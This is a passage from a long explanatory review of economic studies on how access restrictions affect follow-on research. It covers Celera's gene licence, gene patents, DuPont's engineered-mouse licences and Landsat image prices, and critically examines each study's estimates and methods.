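These figures come from linear models, which estimate an absolute difference, like the subtraction in the earlier citation example. An appendix repeats the analysis with models suited to counts and yes-or-no outcomes, and the size of the effect in this comparison depends heavily on the choice of model. In the Poisson model, the reduction in publications stays near 40 percent even with every adjustment. But the reduction in diagnostic tests falls to between 10 and 13 percent once the model includes earlier papers, and the reduction in well-established links becomes too small to distinguish from zero. A few famous genes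 have far more publications than the rest, which may explain why the linear and Poisson estimates differ.

The definition of a Celera gene may also bias the result. Cells can copy one gene into several different molecules called messenger RNAs. Williams assigned a gene to Celera only if Celera had been first to sequence all of its known messenger RNAs. Scientists find more messenger RNAs for the genes they study more. If a later project discovered a new one, the gene could move from Celera's group to the comparison group because it had attracted research. This would exaggerate the harm from Celera's licence, but it can affect only a minority of genes, since the typical gene has only one known messenger RNA.

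### The same genes before and after release

A difference-in-differences comparison avoids much of this problem by following each gene over time. Williams included fixed effects for each gene and each year from 2001 to 2009, then tested whether research on Celera's genes rose, relative to other genes, when the public project released them.

Celera's terms were associated with 0.11 fewer papers per gene per year, about 45 percent of the average of 0.24. Genes under those terms were also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have any known link to a trait, a difference of about 22 percent of the average. When simple controls for earlier papers replaced the separate baseline for each gene, the publication estimate was 0.12 fewer papers, so those controls captured much of the difference between genes.

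In Williams's event study, publications jumped in the first year after a gene's release and stayed at the higher level. This argues against the possibility that scientists had done the research anyway and merely held back their papers until the gene was free. In that case, publications should have jumped after the release and then fallen back.

Genes released in 2002 had spent only 2001 under Celera's terms, and genes released in 2003 had spent two years. One or two data points are too few to show whether research on these genes was already increasing before their release.

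Celera's genes were newly sequenced in 2001, while many of the comparison genes had been available for longer. Scientists need time to design experiments on a new gene and publish the results. The citation studies include a baseline for age, but this model has no baseline for years since sequencing, so its estimate of the effect of Celera's contract could include some of this normal delay.

The 45 percent also applies only while Celera's terms were in force. The 1,047 genes released in 2002 spent one year under those terms and the 635 released in 2003 spent two, a total of 2,317 gene-years. A loss of 0.11 papers per gene-year gives about 250 missing papers, well below even the adjusted figure of 450 to 550 from the previous comparison. The difference could be due to research that stayed lower after release, which the before-and-after comparison would miss. It could equally be due to a selection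 effect that the adjustments failed to remove.

### Genes released a year apart

The most convincing comparison uses only Celera's 1,682 genes. All of them became available under the same terms in 2001, and the public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. If the order was close to random, comparing the two groups shows the effect of one more year under Celera's terms. Both groups became available at the same time, so the start-up period cannot explain a difference between them.

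Here the publications from 1970 to 2000 did not significantly predict which genes came out late (p = 0.169). This suggests that the public project did not release the most promising of Celera's genes first, whether or not it was trying to. However, the test used only 1,682 genes, compared with 4,533 in the comparison for 2001, so it was less able to detect a real difference. Still, the public project was by then working through the whole genome on a fixed schedule, and the order in which it filled the remaining gaps probably had little to do with how promising each gene was.

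In 2001 the two groups had similar numbers of papers and similar shares of genes with known links. Publications on the first group rose in 2002, when it became free, and publications on the second group rose in 2003. After that, papers on the two groups appeared at about the same rate. The share of genes with a known link also rose in the first group in 2002, but the second group had still not caught up by the end of the data, years after every gene had become free.

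Williams describes this pattern as the permanent loss of a year of research. In an invented example, if 25 percent of the first group had a known link in 2004 and 28 percent in 2005, a second group that had lost a year would reach 25 percent in 2005 and 28 percent in 2006. To test this, she compared the first group in each year with the second group a year later, and found no statistically significant difference in any year.

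That is weaker than showing they were equal. The gap in known links was significant at the 5 percent level only in 2007 and 2008, and at the 10 percent level in 2003 and 2006. The gap in publications reached the 10 percent level only in 2002. With estimates this noisy, a loss of six or eighteen months might fit the data nearly as well, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its duration.

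NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), a summary of an earlier version of the study, suggests that the gap lasted because of increasing returns. Once scientists know something about a gene, the next discovery about it becomes easier, so genes studied earlier stay ahead. The later results don't require this explanation. If increasing returns were strong, the late group should have kept attracting fewer papers each year, but its annual publications caught up. A group of genes that starts a year late and then attracts papers at the same rate as the other will stay behind in total publications without any further disadvantage.

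### Where the 20 to 30 percent comes from

Williams bases the headline range on the adjusted estimates from the comparison of Celera's genes with other genes. The larger figures of 33 to 40 percent are unadjusted, so they include the selection effect. The 45 percent figure is for papers per year while Celera's terms lasted, and the same reduction would be a much smaller share of the total over the whole nine years. The headline range is a rough centre for the evidence, and some of the estimates behind it fall outside, including the adjusted figures of 12 and 15 percent for publications and one of 35 percent for gene–trait links.

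The result for product development is less certain than the result for scientific research. GeneTests.org showed which diagnostic tests existed in 2009 but not when they had become available, so there is no before-and-after evidence for them. They appear only in the comparison with other genes, which is the most vulnerable to selection bias. For scientific research, the three comparisons have different weaknesses but point in the same direction, and the estimated effect is close in size to one for engineered mice. Celera's licence probably did some harm to research on its genes, but a figure of 20 to 30 percent is more precise than the estimates justify.

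### Research that moved, and genes that came early

Fewer papers on Celera's genes need not mean fewer papers overall, because a geneticist put off by the contract might have studied a different gene. Williams acknowledges this displacement and cites surveys in which restricted access to data and materials appeared to change which projects biomedical scientists chose. Her comparisons could hardly detect it, because even if all 1,400 missing papers had moved to the other 26,200 genes, those genes would have gained only about 0.05 of a paper each. If all the papers did move, society lost only the difference in value between the projects scientists abandoned and the ones they took up.

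Williams also takes Celera's participation in the race as given. Many observers thought Celera's arrival made the public project speed up, and she warns that her results cannot show whether the company did more harm than good. By a rough calculation, Celera's terms covered 2,317 gene-years, equivalent to about a month for each of the other 26,200 genes. If Celera's entry brought forward the sequencing of those genes by more than a month on average, and a month's delay does about the same harm for any gene, research as a whole benefited. The public project had brought its completion date forward by two years.

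This does not justify the terms, because Celera might have entered the race for some other reward. Williams suggests that a government or another buyer could have paid the company a fixed sum to put its genes into the public domain. The estimates indicate what such a purchase would have been worth to other researchers, provided that Celera would still have entered.

### Patents on human genes

Celera's contract was an unusual and short-lived restriction. Patents on human genes affected far more companies and lasted much longer. At the time of Williams's study, the US Supreme Court was about to rule on whether these patents were valid, and Williams noted that nobody had direct evidence of how they affected later products.

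Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) summarises several earlier studies, including the one on Celera, as showing that patents and similar rights might deter follow-on innovation by upwards of 30 percent. The evidence was mostly counts of citations in papers or patents, though the Celera study did count diagnostic tests. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams presented a new paper on gene patents that year, and its result was a surprise given the earlier findings. The published version, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), concludes that gene patents had on average "no quantitatively important effect" on follow-on innovation.

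Sampat and Williams used successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to identify the exact gene sequences that each one claimed, and linked these to later scientific research and commercial investment in the same genes. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable than other genes even before anyone patented them. A simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes could therefore hide real damage from patents, whereas in the Celera study a simple comparison exaggerates the damage because Celera ended up with less promising genes.

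One way to deal with this is to compare genes in granted patent applications with genes in refused ones. Someone thought every gene in both groups was worth an application, which removes most of the difference between genes that companies wanted and genes they ignored. But the granted applications may still have been stronger. If the patent office tended to approve claims on better-understood genes, the two groups would have differed before any patent was granted.

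### Using the leniency of patent examiners

The other approach uses an instrumental variable, a source of near-random variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment. The treatment is whether a patent is granted, and the instrument is the leniency of the examiner who handles the application. Some examiners approve a much larger share of applications than others. If chance largely decides which examiner gets an application, two equally promising genes can have different odds of being patented.

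In an invented example, lenient examiners grant 60 percent of applications and strict examiners grant 40 percent. Genes whose applications went to lenient examiners later average 1.98 papers, and those whose applications went to strict examiners average 2.00.

effect of a patent = (1.98 − 2.00) / (0.60 − 0.40) = −0.1 papers

The two groups of applications differ by only 0.02 papers, but the examiner's leniency changed the outcome for only one application in five. If the whole difference comes from those applications, dividing it by 0.20 gives a loss of 0.1 papers per patent, or 5 percent.

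The same division magnifies chance variation. If the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.15, and the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 20 percent to a gain of about 10 percent. Such a study would provide little evidence about moderate harm. For a finding of no effect to rule out losses as large as those in the Celera study, it would need many applications, or examiners who differ more in their leniency. Sampat and Williams need that precision because they draw a conclusion about the size of the effect.

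The method also depends on three assumptions about examiners. First, applications must reach them without regard to a gene's promise, at least among examiners who handle the same technology in the same period. A lenient examiner who specialises in cancer genes would bias the comparison. Second, leniency must affect research only through the decision to grant. If lenient examiners also decide faster or allow broader claims, the estimate mixes those effects with the effect of the patent. Third, a lenient examiner must be willing to grant any application that a strict examiner would grant.

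Even when all this holds, the estimate covers only applications whose outcome depended on which examiner reviewed them. It provides little evidence about patents so well founded that every examiner would have granted them, and owners might defend those patents most vigorously.

Neither approach measures the effect of a pending application on research. The patent office can take years to decide, and during that time a rival company faces the same uncertainty whether the application eventually succeeds or fails. If that uncertainty deterred research, it would have done so in both groups, so the comparison would not detect it. The finding is about the effect of granting a patent rather than refusing it, when many companies had already applied.

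### Why a contract might deter research when a patent does not

The two studies concern the same genome and share an author. Their findings can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because Celera's licence and the patents worked differently.

To get a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention publicly. Scientists could usually also find the sequence of a patented gene in public databases. Anyone could view Celera's genes too, but only after agreeing to terms that prohibited passing the data on. A biologist who put a Celera sequence into a shared database or sent it to a collaborator risked breaching the contract. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Under the terms, academics could use the data freely for non-commercial research, but many of them hoped to develop commercial products, and the boundary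 between commercial and non-commercial research was unclear.

Enforcement also differs. A scientist can use a patented gene without signing anything, and often without knowing that the patent exists. The owner has to notice the use, decide that it is worth pursuing, and go to court. Celera's users had to accept its conditions before they saw any data, so even cautious users with no commercial plans knew that Celera might object to their work.

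Companies had another reason to stay away from Celera's genes. Suppose a diagnostic test costs $6 million to develop and would bring in $10 million. A company that negotiates a licence before starting can refuse any deal that leaves it less than $6 million. If it negotiates afterwards, it has already spent the money, and Celera might demand half the revenue. That would leave the company with $5 million, a loss of $1 million, so a company that foresees this won't develop the test. Economic theory predicts that both sides will therefore agree on terms in advance. Yet Williams found that Celera's licences were often, if not always, negotiated after the research, and among chemical and drug companies generally, only 23 percent of licences were negotiated before it. Negotiating early was also risky, because the company would have to reveal its idea to Celera, which was developing genetic products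 itself.

Some of these problems also apply to patents, so they can't fully explain the gap between the two results. That gap may also be smaller than the headline estimates suggest. The estimates of Celera's effect on publications fall as low as 12 percent after adjustment, and they include any harm from a gene's absence from the usual databases, which patents did not cause. The two sets of genes also differ, because companies sought patents on promising genes, while Celera was left with less promising ones.

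Timing is a less persuasive explanation. Celera's restrictions were due to end within two years, so a scientist could reasonably wait, while waiting for a patent to expire would take most of a career. But if scientists had only been waiting, they should have published a burst of papers when the restrictions ended, and they did not.

The evidence best fits the view that contracts that control access to data deter more research than rights that an owner must enforce afterwards. Neither study tested this directly, which would require comparing genes under a contract with similar genes under a patent at the same time. An average patent effect near zero also leaves room for exceptions. Myriad Genetics' patents on the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, which were at the centre of the Supreme Court case, could have held back testing for those two genes even if thousands of other patents had no effect.

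## Engineered mice freed from DuPont's licence terms

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice and required academics to sign a demanding licence before using mice made by either method. Two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in July 1998 and July 1999, replaced that licence with a simple, royalty-free one for non-profit research. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the change to estimate how much research the old terms had held back.

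The case bears on whether control over access deters more research than a right that the owner must enforce afterwards, a question the Celera and patent studies left open. Before the agreements, scientists could hardly get mice made by the Cre-lox method, while mice made by the other method, called OncoMice, circulated informally under the threat of a lawsuit.

The detailed figures below come from a working paper by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) with the same title as the published article. The American Economic Association's summary of the article, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), gives the same number of mice and the same publication years. Aghion repeated the working paper's main ratios in a lecture, *Économie de la science* (2016), nine months after the article came out.

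### Two ways to engineer a mouse

For most of the twentieth century, biologists who wanted a mouse with a particular disease had to find a spontaneous mutant and breed from it. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit repository in Maine, bred and distributed these mice. In the 1980s biologists learned to change chosen genes instead. Mario Capecchi's group at the University of Utah developed the knock-out method, which deletes a gene from every cell of the mouse.

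Philip Leder at Harvard developed the OncoMouse, partly with DuPont's money, by adding a cancer-causing gene to a mouse embryo. The mouse is prone to tumours, so researchers can use it to study how cancer starts and to test treatments.

DuPont's own scientists developed Cre-lox, which switches a gene on or off in a chosen tissue. To delete a gene, researchers breed two kinds of mice together. In one, the gene lies between two short DNA sequences called lox sites. The other makes an enzyme called Cre in a single tissue, such as the liver. In offspring that inherit both changes, Cre cuts out the gene in liver cells and leaves it intact elsewhere. This is useful because deleting a vital gene from the whole body often kills the embryo.

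Making a new line of mice took at least 18 months of laboratory work, so most scientists preferred to get an existing one.

### What DuPont demanded

The University of Utah patented the knock-out method but never enforced the patent against other researchers, and the Jackson Laboratory sold knock-out mice for roughly what they cost to supply. DuPont's much stricter licence required annual reports on the progress of experiments and limited the informal swapping of mice between academics. It also gave DuPont "reach-through" rights to a share of the revenue from any commercial product developed with the mice. A university that used an OncoMouse to find a drug would owe DuPont money even if the drug contained nothing DuPont had invented.

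Very few universities signed DuPont's licence. In 1992 Ken Paigen, then director of the Jackson Laboratory, announced that he would distribute OncoMice without one. Some scientists took them, but many were wary of using them, especially for applied projects that might attract DuPont's lawyers.

No repository carried Cre-lox mice until 1998, so a scientist who wanted one usually had to ask its developer. Developers often expected co-authorship in return, and these exchanges broke most universities' rules.

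| Type of mouse | Access before the agreements | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox | Private exchange, often in return for co-authorship, or DuPont's licence | Jackson Laboratory and universities, under a simple licence from July 1998 |
| OncoMouse | Jackson Laboratory and private exchange, with a risk of being sued, or DuPont's licence | Jackson Laboratory, under a simple licence from July 1999 |
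| Knock-out and spontaneous | Generally open, at about the cost of supply | No change |

NIH negotiated both agreements with DuPont and the Jackson Laboratory, and its director, Harold Varmus, took part in the talks. DuPont gave up its reach-through claims on academic research. Each university now needed a single licence covering the whole institution, and its scientists could get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee. The agreements covered only internal research at non-profit institutions, so companies still had to deal with DuPont.

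The licence change has an advantage as a natural experiment because it applied to every mouse made by a given method, so nobody chose promising mice for better access. Every mouse in the study also existed before the terms changed. However, NIH acted under pressure from scientists who wanted the mice, and that pressure may have grown because demand was growing. Murray and colleagues argue that the date was largely unexpected, since the parties could have reached a deal at any time from the early 1990s.

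### Ownership and openness as incentives

Economists disagree about what looser terms should do to early research. In the traditional view, ownership rewards it. If later researchers can build on a discovery without paying, the discoverer keeps less of the final value and has less reason to begin. Murray and colleagues express this in a model with two stages of research:

value to the discoverer = A × p × (pV − ψ − w) − w

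Here V is the value of the finished product, p is the chance that a stage succeeds, and w is the cost of a researcher for one stage. Openness lets the second researcher keep an extra amount ψ at the discoverer's expense, but it can also help the discoverer by raising A, the chance that somebody suitable takes up the discovery.

Suppose a product is worth $60 million, each stage costs $4 million and succeeds half the time, and under strict terms there is a 50% chance that someone tries to develop the discovery. The discoverer can then expect 0.5 × 0.5 × (30 − 0 − 4) − 4 = $2.5 million. If openness transfers $6 million to the second researcher and changes nothing else, this falls to $1 million. But if openness also raises the chance that someone tries to develop the discovery to 90%, the discoverer can expect $5 million, twice as much as under strict terms.

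The second theory starts from academic freedom. A company can order its scientists to do the obvious next experiment, whereas an academic does it only if she wants to, which happens with probability α. The company therefore makes progress with probability p and the university with probability αp, but the company has to pay (1 − α)z more in wages, where z is the extra pay that compensates a scientist for doing unwanted work. If V is the value of success at the last stage, the company is the better place for that stage when (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pV > z. At earlier stages the expected value of what follows is smaller than V, so the condition is harder to meet, and early research tends to belong in universities.

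Openness makes this freedom less wasteful because, if the scientist who holds a mouse loses interest, another who has read about it can take it up. If this happens with probability φ, the chance of progress rises from αp to [α + (1 − α)φ]p. When α is 0.6 and both φ and p are 0.5, the chance rises from 30 to 40 percent. Scientists with unrestricted access will also try ideas that the discoverer would never have considered, and some of these begin new lines of research.

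Both theories predict more follow-on research when restrictions fall, so a rise in citations would be consistent with either. The openness theory also predicts more new users and more varied topics, while the simple form of the ownership theory predicts fewer new engineered mice.

### Citations to the mice

The Mouse Genome Informatics database catalogues more than 13,000 research mice and links each one to the paper that first described it. Biologists who use a mouse normally cite this paper. Murray and colleagues counted the citations up to 2006 of the 2,171 papers from 1987 to 1998 that described mice of the four types.

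| Type of mouse | Papers | Average year of publication | Citations per paper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cre-lox | 28 | 1996.7 | 14.7 |
| OncoMouse | 102 | 1993.4 | 12.3 |
| Knock-out | 1,895 | 1995.8 | 21.3 |
| Spontaneous | 146 | 1993.5 | 4.0 |

They then ran a difference-in-differences comparison using a negative binomial model with fixed effects for each paper, age and calendar year. As in the cell-line study, the model had a separate term for a transition period, here the year of each agreement and the year after. The intervals in the next table are calculated from the standard errors in the working paper.

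| Estimate | Incidence-rate ratio | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements | 1.30 | 1.15–1.47 |
| First three years after the window | 1.22 | 1.08–1.38 |
| Later years | 1.43 | 1.24–1.65 |
| Cre-lox agreement | 1.47 | 1.17–1.84 |
| OncoMouse agreement | 1.27 | 1.13–1.42 |
| Citations in 50 leading journals only | 1.41 | 1.20–1.65 |

The ratio is larger for Cre-lox, as one would expect if control over access does more harm than the threat of a lawsuit, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

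The kind of research that grew is better evidence. Murray and colleagues divided the citing papers into those published in basic research journals and those published in applied ones. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations from basic journals rose by a factor of 2.21, while those from applied journals hardly changed (1.07). After the OncoMouse agreement, citations from applied journals rose by a factor of 1.57, while those from basic journals hardly changed (1.08). Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

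This fits the barriers scientists had faced before. Basic researchers could already get OncoMice and had little reason to fear DuPont's claim on products they never meant to develop, so mainly applied researchers gained when DuPont dropped it. Cre-lox mice had been scarce for everybody, and the first researchers to take them up were studying what genes do. However, the theory that predicted this was flexible, since it allowed either basic or applied research to gain more depending on which barrier had been higher. The economists also describe the journal scores inconsistently. In the working paper, the highest score means basic science, whereas Aghion's slides label the lowest-scoring journals as basic. The slides are probably wrong, but if the data used their coding, the two results would be reversed.

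### New users and new topics

Murray and colleagues also asked whether the additional citations came from newcomers. In biology the last-named author is usually the head of the laboratory, so they checked whether each citing paper's last author had been the last author of a paper that cited the same mouse in an earlier year. They did the same for institutions, journals and keywords.

| Feature of the citing papers | New to this mouse | Seen before with this mouse |
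|---|---|---|
| Last author | 1.38 | 1.14 (not significant) |
| Institution | 1.27 | 1.13 (significant only at the 10 percent level) |
| Keyword | 1.26 | 0.93 (not significant) |
| Journal | 1.38 | 1.20 |

In each row the difference between the two ratios is statistically significant. The keywords come from the citation database, so authors can't make a paper look novel by choosing unusual ones. The American Economic Association's summary shows that, for papers published between 1992 and 1994, new keywords became more frequent for Cre-lox and OncoMice after 1999. They kept declining for knock-out mice, as usually happens once scientists have explored the obvious uses.

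The figures overstate how sharply newcomers and earlier users differed, because Murray and colleagues counted each author, journal or keyword only once per mouse per year. If a laboratory that already used a mouse went from one paper a year to four, the count of returning authors stayed at one. Similarly, ten more papers on a familiar topic would add little or nothing to the count of old keywords, whereas a single paper on an unfamiliar topic could add several new ones. The ratio of 0.93 therefore doesn't show that research on established topics didn't grow.

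There is also a distortion in the opposite direction, because a newcomer who publishes with a mouse in 2001 and again in 2003 counts as a returning author the second time. Some of the later growth among returning authors therefore comes from people whom the agreements had brought in. This may be why the ratio for returning authors was only 1.06 in the first three years after the window but 1.22 later.

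"New" also means new to one particular mouse, so an author who had worked with knock-out mice for ten years, or with a different Cre-lox mouse, would count as new. Newcomers in this sense made up about three quarters of the distinct last authors in an average year across the whole sample. The agreements clearly widened the group of people working with each mouse, but the data don't show how many of the newcomers had never worked with engineered mice before.

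### Separate trends and a thin baseline

To check for parallel trends, Murray and colleagues gave the affected papers their own trend and let the effect of the agreements change over time. The separate trend was close to zero, at 0.3 percent a year. The effect began at 15 percent, significant at the 10 percent level, and then grew by about 5 percent a year.

This is nearly the same result as the original 30 percent, although the initial effect is only about half as large. An effect that starts at 1.145 and grows by 5 percent a year reaches 1.46 in the sixth year and averages 1.30 over the six years. However, this version depends more on the later growth. Scientists needed time to order and breed the mice, which could explain that growth, but it could also appear if Cre-lox became the favoured method in the early 2000s for technical reasons, which the earlier trend would not reveal.

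The separate trend also weakens the finding about newcomers. The ratios become 1.12 for new authors and 1.03 for returning ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). The gap for keywords remains, at 1.13 against 0.98 (p < 0.001).

Another problem is that the Cre-lox papers were very young when the terms changed. Citation counts seem to start in the year after publication, so a paper from 1997 or 1998 has no count from before the agreement year. The averages in the working paper imply that the 28 Cre-lox papers supply only about 20 article-years before 1998, compared with 196 after the window. The model must estimate most of the rest from how citations to young knock-out papers developed. The 102 OncoMouse papers were several years older and supply a few hundred article-years from before 1998.

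Murray and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for each year and found no significant rise before the agreements, but they say these estimates are imprecise because so few papers were affected. As in the cell-line study, the standard errors don't account for any event that affected many treated papers at once, and there were only two agreements, a year apart.

*The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, 2010), a companion article with the same co-authors, provides a rough check on whether Cre-lox simply became fashionable. It counts US patents whose text mentions Cre-lox or knock-out mice. The 1998 agreement didn't cover companies, and their patenting with Cre-lox mice did not seem to respond to it, while publications by public researchers rose. A sudden fashion should have increased companies' patenting too. But this part of the evidence comes from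 yearly totals rather than a statistical test, and companies' patents rose and fell steeply over the period for other reasons.

### Licence, publicity and distribution

The agreements changed more than the legal terms. Biologists learned from NIH's announcement that the mice were available. For Cre-lox, the Jackson Laboratory also began to collect, breed and distribute the mice, so the ratio of 1.47 combines the effect of a better licence with that of the kind of central distribution that raised citations to deposited cell lines. A funder can't use it to predict what a change of licence would achieve if scientists still had to ask colleagues for the mice.

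The OncoMouse agreement comes closer to a pure change of licence, because the Jackson Laboratory had distributed these mice for years and continued to do so after the legal threat was removed. The OncoMouse papers also have a longer record from before the change, so 1.27 is the more useful estimate of the effect of lifting restrictive terms on a resource people can already get. Even this figure may include a change in citing habits, since a scientist who used an OncoMouse without a licence in 1997 had some reason not to draw attention to it by citing the original paper.

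None of these ratios measures a gain in total research. Murray and colleagues say that scientists deterred by the licence took up different projects, which implies that some of those who came to the mice after 1998 left other work behind. As with Celera's genes, the comparison can't show how much. The agreements added roughly 400 citations a year to the 130 affected papers, about 1 percent of the 40,000 that the knock-out papers drew. Even if all of these citations had merely moved from other papers, the shift towards new topics would have had some value, provided that scientists had kept to familiar uses of these mice because of the cost of access rather than a lack of promising ideas.

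### Whether scientists made fewer new mice

The main risk under the ownership theory is that scientists will make fewer new mice once access is opened, because control over a mouse is part of the reward for making it. The 2009 working paper did not test this, because it followed only mice that already existed when the first agreement came. In the published article, Murray and colleagues conclude from difference-in-differences estimates that greater openness "does not reduce the creation of new genetically engineered mice". Such estimates have to compare the change in the number of new Cre-lox and OncoMice after the agreements with the change in the number of new mice made by methods whose terms stayed the same.

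Counts of new mice are harder to study than citations. Papers on new Cre-lox mice were still rare in the 1990s, with only 28 in the sample by 1998. At ten papers a year, chance alone would typically move the count by about three, so a moderate fall would be hard to distinguish from random variation. A new line also took at least 18 months to make, so many of the mice published in 1999 and 2000 came from projects that began under the old terms. And if Cre-lox was spreading for technical reasons, the number of new mice could have risen even though each scientist had less reason to make one.

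The agreements also had opposing effects on scientists' incentives to make new mice. A biologist with a new Cre-lox mouse could no longer count on trading it for co-authorship once the Jackson Laboratory carried it. But she no longer had to negotiate with DuPont before starting, and she could expect more citations to her paper, which matter for an academic career. A result near zero is plausible if these effects roughly cancelled out, or if academics had never made mice in order to control access to them.

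The inventors of the methods had the most to lose, and counting new mice doesn't measure how they responded. DuPont and Harvard had developed Cre-lox and the OncoMouse in the 1980s, long before NIH intervened. But a company deciding in 2000 whether to develop the next method might have expected NIH to negotiate away its terms for academics too. DuPont kept its rights over commercial users, which limits how discouraging the precedent would have been. Measuring this effect would require tracking companies' investment in new research tools after 1998 and comparing it with investment by companies that did not expect the same treatment.

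## Cheaper satellite images and a cheap motion sensor

The mouse agreements changed legal terms, but in two other cases the main change was in price. In 1995 the price of an image from the US Landsat satellites fell from $4,400 to $2,500. In November 2010 Microsoft launched a $150 games accessory that could do the work of research cameras costing $10,000 to $20,000.

A price cut usually reaches every buyer at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Economists therefore look for places or people that should benefit more than others, such as regions with many satellite images for sale or researchers who already study motion. They also have to ask why the price fell. Sellers often cut prices because technology has improved or demand has changed, and either could affect research directly.

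### Landsat's prices and sharing rules

Landsat has photographed the Earth's land from space since 1972. Scientists compare images of the same place from different years to measure changes such as deforestation and the growth of cities. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied how this research changed when the images became cheaper. The launch prices in the table come from *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), a study of gold exploration.

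| Period | Operator | Price | Sharing between scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1972 | US government | About $10–50 per photograph at launch | No intellectual property restrictions |
| 1985–1995 | Private operator | $4,400 per image | Prohibited |
| From 1995 | US government | $2,500 per image | Free |

The average study covered three areas and would need at least two images of each to measure change. Six images cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 afterwards. If three groups shared one set, each would pay $5,000, less than a fifth of the old cost, so the new sharing rule may have mattered more than the price cut.

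The change followed from a 1992 law, so scientists could have postponed projects for up to three years to wait for it, which would exaggerate the effect.

The images became free online in 2008, too late for this study, whose data end in 2005. Downloads then rose substantially, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*. But people can download free images without using them, so downloads may have grown faster than research.

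### Places with many images and places with few

Nagaraj and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers from 1975 to 2005 that mentioned Landsat. They found about 24,000 papers by more than 34,000 authors. Each Landsat image covers a fixed square, called a "block", about 115 miles on a side. The researchers used software to pick out place names in the papers' titles and abstracts and match them to these blocks.

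The number of Landsat papers published each year grew quickly before 1985, stalled during the commercial period and rose steeply after 1995. Publications in earth and environmental science as a whole showed no such change in trend in 1995.

Nagaraj and colleagues counted the high-quality images of each block that existed in 1985 and split the blocks at the median for a difference-in-differences comparison, since a price cut should help most where there are many images to buy. The 1985 coverage predates the commercial period, so the high prices could not have influenced it. They also included block and year fixed effects.

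| Outcome per block per year | Average | Estimated increase in high-coverage blocks, relative to low-coverage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat papers | 0.15 | By a factor of 3 |
| Papers with at least 100 citations by 2017 | 0.0019 | By a factor of 6 |
| Chance of at least one paper | 4.7% | About 50% |

If the number of papers tripled while the chance that a block had any papers rose by only half, the number of papers per studied block must have doubled, so much of the additional research was concentrated in a limited number of places. The result for highly cited papers is less certain, because there was only about one such paper a year for every 500 blocks.

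The low-coverage blocks serve as the comparison group, but they got the same price cut. If cheaper images also led to more research there, the estimate leaves out that part of the benefit. Displacement would instead make the estimate too high, because a forester who moved her project from a poorly covered region to a well-covered one would widen the gap without adding any research.

The estimate could also depend on whether it uses subtraction or division. If well-covered blocks started with more papers and Landsat research doubled everywhere for reasons unrelated to price, only subtraction would show an effect.

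### Gaps that nobody chose

The comparison is more convincing if chance decided which places had many images. Nagaraj investigated this for the gold study by interviewing people who had planned the early Landsat missions. The satellites stored images on tape recorders, which often failed early. Clouds also made many images useless, since specialists generally can't use an image that is more than 30 percent cloud. Near the equator, storms formed so unpredictably that several attempts might produce only one or two clear images.

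Cloud cover when the satellite passes is close to random, and it changes what scientists can see of a place without changing the place itself. Similar gaps can arise in any resource that covers some items better than others, such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can use such gaps only if they can link outcomes to individual items. In a later presentation, Nagaraj named this as a key condition for both Landsat studies, which matched papers and gold discoveries to the area covered by each image.

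Coverage was not entirely random, however. The mission planners gave priority to the United States, and some regions are cloudy all year. In the gold study, blocks with more images already had more gold discoveries and more research on gold before Landsat launched. Blocks photographed in the first two years were similar to those photographed later, so Nagaraj relied mainly on when each block got its first usable image.

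The study of scientific papers split blocks by the number of images instead, so it depends more on the fixed effects, which can't account for a change in scientists' interest. If tropical deforestation became a more popular topic in the 1990s, research would have grown in cloudy, poorly covered places, and the estimate would be too low.

### Better satellites and cheaper computers

Nagaraj and colleagues tested several other explanations for the growth in well-covered places. The result held when they left out Chinese blocks and when they left out low-coverage blocks with fewer than five images, where research might have been impossible at any price. They also checked whether well-covered blocks had received more new images after 1995, and concluded that this could not explain the result.

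They compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in earth and environmental science, block by block. The number of Landsat papers grew faster, so the increase was not just due to a general rise in research on certain places.

Neither comparison can separate the effect of access from that of other changes that helped satellite research in particular. Computers and image-processing software, for example, became much cheaper during the 1990s, and they help most where there are many images to process. That could have raised the number of Landsat papers in well-covered blocks even if images had still cost $4,400.

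The images also improved, because Landsat 7, launched in 1999, carried a better sensor than its predecessors. Nagaraj and colleagues found that changes in 1999 and 2001 mattered too, though they still estimated a significant effect of the 1995 change when they allowed for the later ones. But any estimate that treats 1995 to 2005 as a single period includes the benefit of better images as well as cheaper ones. There is good evidence that access increased Landsat research, but the factor of 3 is too uncertain to apply to another resource.

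### New authors, places and topics

After 1995 the number of Landsat papers grew faster at universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world than at the top 50, and faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Both differences are statistically significant.

Nagaraj and colleagues then divided the papers published after 1995 into those with at least one author who had used Landsat during the commercial period and those written entirely by newcomers. Newcomers' papers accounted for about two thirds of the places studied for the first time, partly because newcomers wrote more papers and partly because each of their papers was 15 percent more likely to cover a new place.

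Newcomers tended to study places near home. Outside the United States, the average distance between authors and newly studied places was 3,196 km. When Nagaraj and colleagues hypothetically assigned established Landsat users to the same places, the average was 5,799 km. This suggests that without the newcomers, researchers would have studied many of these places later.

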